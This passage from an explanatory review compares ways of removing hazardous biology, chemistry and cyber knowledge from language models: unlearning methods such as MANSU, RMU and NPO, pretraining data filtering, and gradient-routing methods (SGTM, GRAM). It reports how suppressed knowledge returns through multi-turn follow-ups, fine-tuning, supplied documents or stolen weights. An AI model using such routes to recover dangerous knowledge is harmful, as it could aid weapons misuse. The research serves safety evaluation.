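MANSU, which concentrates unlearning in the layers most responsible for hazardous answers, also enlarges any weight change that is too small to survive rounding. In the example above, it would raise the weight from 0.0003 to 0.00114, which rounds to 0.00084 instead of 0. Sadhu and colleagues call this a guarantee, but they set the minimum change to the narrowest gap between rounded values. Where the gaps are wider, a change of that size could still be lost in rounding.

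The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The retain questions are ones the model should still be able to answer, and its accuracy on them before unlearning matched the first column of figures.

| Model and subject | Original | After MANSU | After MANSU and compression | Retain questions after MANSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3 | 43.0 | 39.0 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry | 53.3 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
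| Llama-3.1-8B, cyber | 47.7 | 32.3 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B, biology | 80.3 | 61.7 | 58.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B, chemistry | 56.0 | 30.7 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B, cyber | 53.7 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 54.1 |

Compression never restored the knowledge, and MMLU scores stayed within three points of the original. But MANSU often removed fairly little of the knowledge. After compression, Qwen still had 60 percent of its above-chance accuracy in biology and 75 percent in cybersecurity. The best result was in chemistry on Qwen, where only 8 percent remained, but accuracy on the retain questions also fell by almost 20 points.

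Sadhu and colleagues say that compression strengthens MANSU's forgetting, because every score fell a little further. But they don't report how the original models score after compression, so part of the fall may be ordinary damage from rounding. The enlarged weight changes also can't be the only reason MANSU's forgetting survives compression. When the researchers left them out on Llama, the biology score still didn't rise after compression, although it started higher, at 51.3 percent.

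To check whether MANSU removes knowledge or suppresses it, the researchers traced which connections contributed to the answers before and after unlearning. With $s_e$ for a connection's contribution in the original model and $s_e'$ for its contribution afterwards, their measure, Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD), is

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e - s_e'|}{\sum_e |s_e|}$$

A value of 0 means the connections contribute exactly as before, which would suggest suppression. A value of 1 means they have all stopped contributing. On the WMDP subjects, MANSU scored between 1.04 and 1.14, while LUNAR, which redirects the model towards saying it can't answer, scored at most 0.04.

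A high value can also mean that a method has damaged the whole model. SimNPO scored higher than MANSU on Llama, but it reduced the model's MMLU score to about chance. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measure how much the activations change outside the target layers, and MANSU changes them much less than SimNPO does.

Even so, the measure doesn't show that knowledge was removed. MANSU scored 1.09 on Qwen's biology knowledge, yet the model still answered 61.7 percent of the biology questions correctly. The knowledge must have survived, either in connections outside the traced ones or in the same connections working differently. A test like Deeb and Roger's would be more convincing, because retraining can use knowledge wherever it is stored.

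### What comes back in conversation

Suppressed knowledge can return without any change to the weights. In March 2026, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* reported how unlearned models did on WMDP's biology questions when the conversation continued after their first answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The second column of figures comes from a follow-up that gave no information about the right answer, so a model without the knowledge should have stayed at 25 percent. The last column covers only questions the model first got wrong. Its first choice was ruled out, so guessing among the other three options would give 33 percent. Gradient ascent and NPO both included training on a retain set.

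| Model | First answer | After a follow-up | Second choice among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 25.7 | 48.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | 51.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | 25.5 | 32.7 | 59.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.5 | 36.6 | 50.7 |
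| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 34.9 |

On Llama, more than half of the apparent forgetting from gradient ascent and NPO disappeared after the follow-up. On Zephyr, about a fifth disappeared for gradient ascent and about a third for NPO. All four unlearned models also scored well above guessing in the last column, which is further evidence that they still had the knowledge. NPO on Zephyr did about as well there as the original model, and the other three did better than the originals, probably because a larger share of their first mistakes were on questions they could answer.

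RMU was much steadier. The study attributes this to rigid behaviour rather than removal of the knowledge, because the RMU model on Llama changed only 17.6 percent of its wrong answers even after being told they were wrong. But it also did little better than guessing when it couldn't repeat its first choice, so rigidity isn't the whole explanation. Both results would make sense if RMU works mainly by adding noise whenever the text is about the forgotten subject, since every turn of the conversation would trigger the noise again.

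Models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO also became steadier when the unlearning was stronger, but they almost stopped changing their answers. In Llama, some of the unlearned knowledge also returned after conversation on an unrelated subject. A developer who tests a chatbot with one question at a time could therefore miss knowledge that returns in ordinary use.

### When suppression is enough

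Suppression can still be enough when users can only send prompts to a model that a company hosts and monitors. But it has to last through a conversation, and judging by the biology results, RMU does this better than gradient ascent and NPO.

The case for suppression is strongest with chemical weapons knowledge in a hosted chatbot, because a novice would need many correct answers. Even imperfect suppression would make those answers harder to get, and each further attempt would give the company another chance to notice.

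Suppression depends more on filters when the output is a sexual image, because a single image is enough to do harm. A company that hosts a general-purpose image generator can check every picture before the user sees it and block all sexual content, without having to judge whether anyone consented. The filter would also block any CSAM it detects. Suppression reduces the number of such pictures the filter has to catch.

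Suppressing cyberattack knowledge can slow down users of a hosted model, but an agent that can try again and see the results has more chances to get around the suppression. Full removal wouldn't solve every problem either. Roger points out that if a company wants its model to help students with hacking exercises, the same knowledge will help criminals, and the company can rarely tell from an account which of them is asking.

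Suppression is much less reliable once users can fine-tune the model, even if the company never releases the weights. Li and colleagues suggested unlearning partly to protect hosted models that customers can fine-tune. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that RMU would offer little protection against a customer who fine-tuned the model on even some of the unlearned facts. A company that relies on suppression would therefore have to check its customers' training data or refuse to fine-tune the model on dangerous subjects.

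Suppression also fails if somebody steals the weights, or if an employee with access to them misuses the model. The company's filters and account checks no longer apply, and the thief can do whatever someone who downloads an open-weight model can do. Suppression may still deter people who use an open-weight model as released, but it can't be the main protection against anyone willing to retrain the model.

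## Does filtering or separating the data during training work better?

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and most methods leave much of it in the weights. A developer can also act earlier, either by keeping dangerous text out of the training data or by steering what the model learns from it into a small part of the network and later deleting that part. In experiments on language models, both approaches made dangerous knowledge harder to restore by retraining than unlearning did, but the developer has to find the dangerous text before training begins.

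### Filtering the training text

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether a model trained without text about biological threats would resist later attempts to train it on that material. A language model listed key terms from WMDP's biology forget set, and software searched every training document for them. The roughly 92 percent of documents with few or none of these terms went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and remove those it flagged as hazardous. It needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train a model.

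They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The stronger filter used only the keyword search and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in the final stage. The weaker filter added the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share of documents removed there to 5.0 percent.

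*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien's filter catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous, so much of the discarded text was harmless. Filtering smaller pieces of text might discard less of it. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. The experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

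O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did no better than guessing on the version of the biology test in which a model rates each answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models answered fewer correctly than the unfiltered model, but more than models treated with Circuit Breakers, a representation-based unlearning method. Filtering did not appear to reduce knowledge outside biology.

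The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models treated with earlier post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

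These attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, well beyond the attacks tested in most unlearning papers. They would still be cheap for a company or a government, so the result is better evidence about amateurs than about well-funded groups. The models were also weak, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on WMDP biology. A stronger model might infer more of what the filter had removed. The filter also had an unusually clear target, because its keywords came from the same body of papers as the benchmark. A developer filtering for a less well-documented hazard would have to choose keywords some other way.

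O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, much as Roger had suggested for unlearning. This often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text taught the models how to guess at biology questions.

### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use knowledge supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract.

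Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely stopped it from using hazardous text in the prompt. The two defences therefore cover different weaknesses. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, none of the defences worked.

They point out that someone who can find the right document doesn't need the model to repeat it. This is convincing for a question with a one-line answer, but less so when a novice can find a difficult paper and needs help understanding it. The weakness could even be useful to a company that hosts its model, since it could give only approved users a version that consults a library of specialist texts.

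### The nearest test for chemical weapons

*Deep Ignorance* covers only biology. The closest published experiment on chemical weapons is by Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered Anthropic's training data to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, then trained models from scratch.

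Accuracy on hazardous WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Filtering did not significantly reduce performance in general knowledge, coding or ordinary science. But the unfiltered model had so little harmful knowledge to begin with that the whole effect of filtering is under three percentage points, and the researchers give no separate figure for chemistry. They left retraining to future work.

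Their attempts to build the filter show how hard the labelling is. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best was a large model following written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. They instead used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. Real documents apparently differed too much from the artificial ones. They also found that a filter that was too aggressive mostly removed ordinary chemistry and biology, the same problem that makes chemistry hard to unlearn.

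### Gradient routing

A model learns from any dangerous document that the filter misses. Gradient routing is an attempt to limit that damage. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping the training loss the same but changing which weights each piece of text can update.

One unlearning experiment added extra neurons to a language model, trained it so that chosen text mostly updated those neurons, and then deleted them. Training briefly on ordinary text afterwards repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

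Their first test used a very small model trained on children's stories, and the forget set was the stories that mentioned forests or trees. When all of those stories were labeled, filtering was the most robust method. Before any retraining, RMU did best, but retraining the models on 64 stories from the forget set undid most of its effect. Gradient routing was no more robust than RMU after the researchers allowed for the general damage it had done. When some of the forget stories were unlabeled, gradient routing did better than the other methods, including filtering, although it made the model worse at other stories.

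They also tried a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing just 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was not selective. After a little repair training, and retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on biology and only 0.03 higher on web text. That is a real difference, but retraining on two texts is a very weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

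### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

Shilov and colleagues, whose paper appeared in December 2025, refined this into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The developer first reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the dangerous subject. In their largest experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Training then treats each text according to its label:

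| Label | Weights the model uses to predict the text | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | General weights only | General weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose a model has one general weight of 0.8 and one reserved weight of 0.1, and a dangerous text gives them gradients of 0.2 and −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training would move them to 0.78 and 0.15. SGTM discards the general weight's gradient, so only the reserved weight changes, to 0.15. Setting the reserved weight to zero at the end of training therefore removes everything the model learned from this text.

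When the model trains on texts labeled harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the general weights learn to work without them. Deleting the reserved weights at the end then does less damage to the model.

### Why a wrong label does less damage

If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. Under SGTM, a missed document can also update the general weights, but it mostly doesn't. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

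Their explanation is that training changes a model less when it already predicts a word well. For example, the general weights alone might give the next word in an unlabelled virology paper a probability $p$ of 0.1, so the push on that word's score, $1 - p$, would be 0.9. If the reserved weights have already learned some virology from labelled papers and raise that probability to 0.8, the push drops to 0.2, leaving much less for the general weights to learn.

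One of their experiments shows the effect on a small scale. They trained a model so that the word "California" could update only one number in the activations of most layers. Words they hadn't restricted in this way, such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that number.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets through. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, although it had read 144 million unlabelled tokens. The leakage was therefore

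$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

For filtering, the same measure is 100 percent by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million weights. However, the loss on English was somewhat higher than with filtering.

Dangerous chemistry is harder to separate from ordinary chemistry than Spanish is from English, because the two kinds of chemistry share nearly all their words, while Spanish and English share few.

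### How SGTM compares with RMU

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the target, and a model with 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU and two filters. One filter removed the biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

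| Method | Retraining steps to full recovery | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering biology | 325 | 85 |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

The full dataset had 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7 percent, or about 137 million, were biology text. Recovering the knowledge after SGTM or the stricter filter took about two thirds as many biology tokens as that, which looks like learning the subject again. Recovering it after RMU took about a tenth of the 137 million. This is some of the clearest evidence that filtering or separating data during training removes knowledge that RMU mostly hides.

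All four models did recover in the end, so none of these methods stops somebody who has enough of the right text.

SGTM has only a small advantage over filtering, its closest alternative. For any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter, which removed articles on those subjects. But it used computing power 5 or 6 percent less efficiently, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Part of the SGTM model's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly lower general ability. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match that ability, SGTM's lead over the biology-only filter disappeared in the later stages of retraining.

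These models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP, so every result measures how well they predict text, not what a user could get them to do.

### GRAM: modules that switch on and off

SGTM produces a model with knowledge of the dangerous subject and a copy without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extends this to several subjects with a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). AE Studio, a technology company, did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

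GRAM adds a few small modules to the MLP in every layer, one for each subject. If $E_1$ is the general part of the layer and $E_2$ to $E_5$ are four modules, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{5} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Each $m_i$ switches one module on or off. The general part is always on and the four switches are independent, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible settings. A developer who filtered the data instead would need 16 training runs to offer the same options. With GRAM, the developer could give a vetted virology laboratory a version with only the virology module on, and give the public a version with all four modules off.

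During training, text about virology always updates the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during these updates, but in the main experiment Roland and colleagues also updated the general weights on about half of the specialist batches, a share they can adjust. In a test on children's stories, with story topics in place of dangerous subjects, updating the general weights on all the specialist text improved the model on both the topics it was meant to keep and those it was meant to lose.

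A model's score is how far through training an ordinary model, which reads everything, had the same loss. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training. These are the results on children's stories for a model with 26 million weights. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the text it is meant to forget.

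| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matches filtering almost exactly. On this scale, retraining restored about 40 percent of what GRAM and filtering had removed, and about 90 percent of what MaxEnt had removed. The scores for removed topics look high because most of what a model needs to predict a children's story doesn't depend on the story's topic.

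### GRAM on realistic subjects

The next experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25 percent of the training text. Roland and colleagues again found that GRAM came close to filtering in all five settings they compared, whether the model had no modules or any one of the four. GRAM needed one training run to cover these settings, while filtering needed five. Retraining mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt.

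In a separate test, the model ran with all four modules switched on, a combination not used in training, and predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on. This is encouraging for the 16 settings, but most of them remain untested.

A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then trained a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, for each subject. The adapters matched GRAM in most tests, but performance dropped when they were used together. The methods also differed in how well they tolerated missing labels. When the researchers hid a random half of the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and the adapters both scored 0.85. However, a real classifier's misses aren't random. It tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that use unusual terms, and absorption may work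 less well on those.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with virology as the one subject to keep. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, except that the largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to its settings. The two largest sizes had one run each. Removal became more effective as the models grew, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. They note that the bigger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects that were meant to be removed.

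The comparison was with MaxEnt, not with RMU or the newer representation-based methods, and the retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject, so this result doesn't establish that GRAM beats unlearning in general. It does agree with Shilov's result for RMU, though, and MaxEnt failed even against this small amount of retraining.

### What these methods cost

Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all depend on decisions the developer makes before training, so they can't address a hazard identified after a model is finished until the next training run. Unlearning is the only one of these approaches that works on an existing model, and it can start the same day the hazard is identified.

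GRAM and SGTM also need labeled data. They tolerate missing labels, but someone still has to decide which chemistry or security texts count as dangerous, and the methods separate whatever that person chose. Anthropic considers entanglement the deeper problem, since some dangerous abilities may overlap with general knowledge so much that no method can separate them cleanly.

Cyberattack skill is a likely example. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems. The evaluation measured how well the model predicted more such papers and did not test whether it could carry out attacks. The general weights were trained on a large amount of ordinary code, so if a capable model can work out attack techniques from programming skill, deleting the module would not stop it.

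No published test of SGTM or GRAM covers chemical weapons knowledge. Shilov's work includes chemistry only as a field related to biology. The biology results give some reason for optimism that these methods would work for specialist detail, but not for what a model can infer from general principles.

The researchers haven't tested whether GRAM's separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and they expect building GRAM into a commercial training process would take considerable effort.

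### What developers say they do

Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and may never do so. Chen and Tucker tested filtering on models trained for the experiment, and they don't report whether any released Claude model was trained on data filtered the same way.

OpenAI has been more explicit about the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that OpenAI had also hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o. She said that companies reveal little about their training data because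 of competition and copyright worries.

O'Brien and colleagues list several such statements, including ones from Meta and Anthropic. They write that none gives precise details of what the company removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien remarked that he had seen little on the subject from developers of open models, who have the most to gain from filtering.

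No developer appears to have claimed that a released language model relies on unlearning for its safety. Companies mention filtering instead, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it achieves. For instance, Reflection AI's Beam still answered most of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly after data filtering, though the company may have been filtering for something else.
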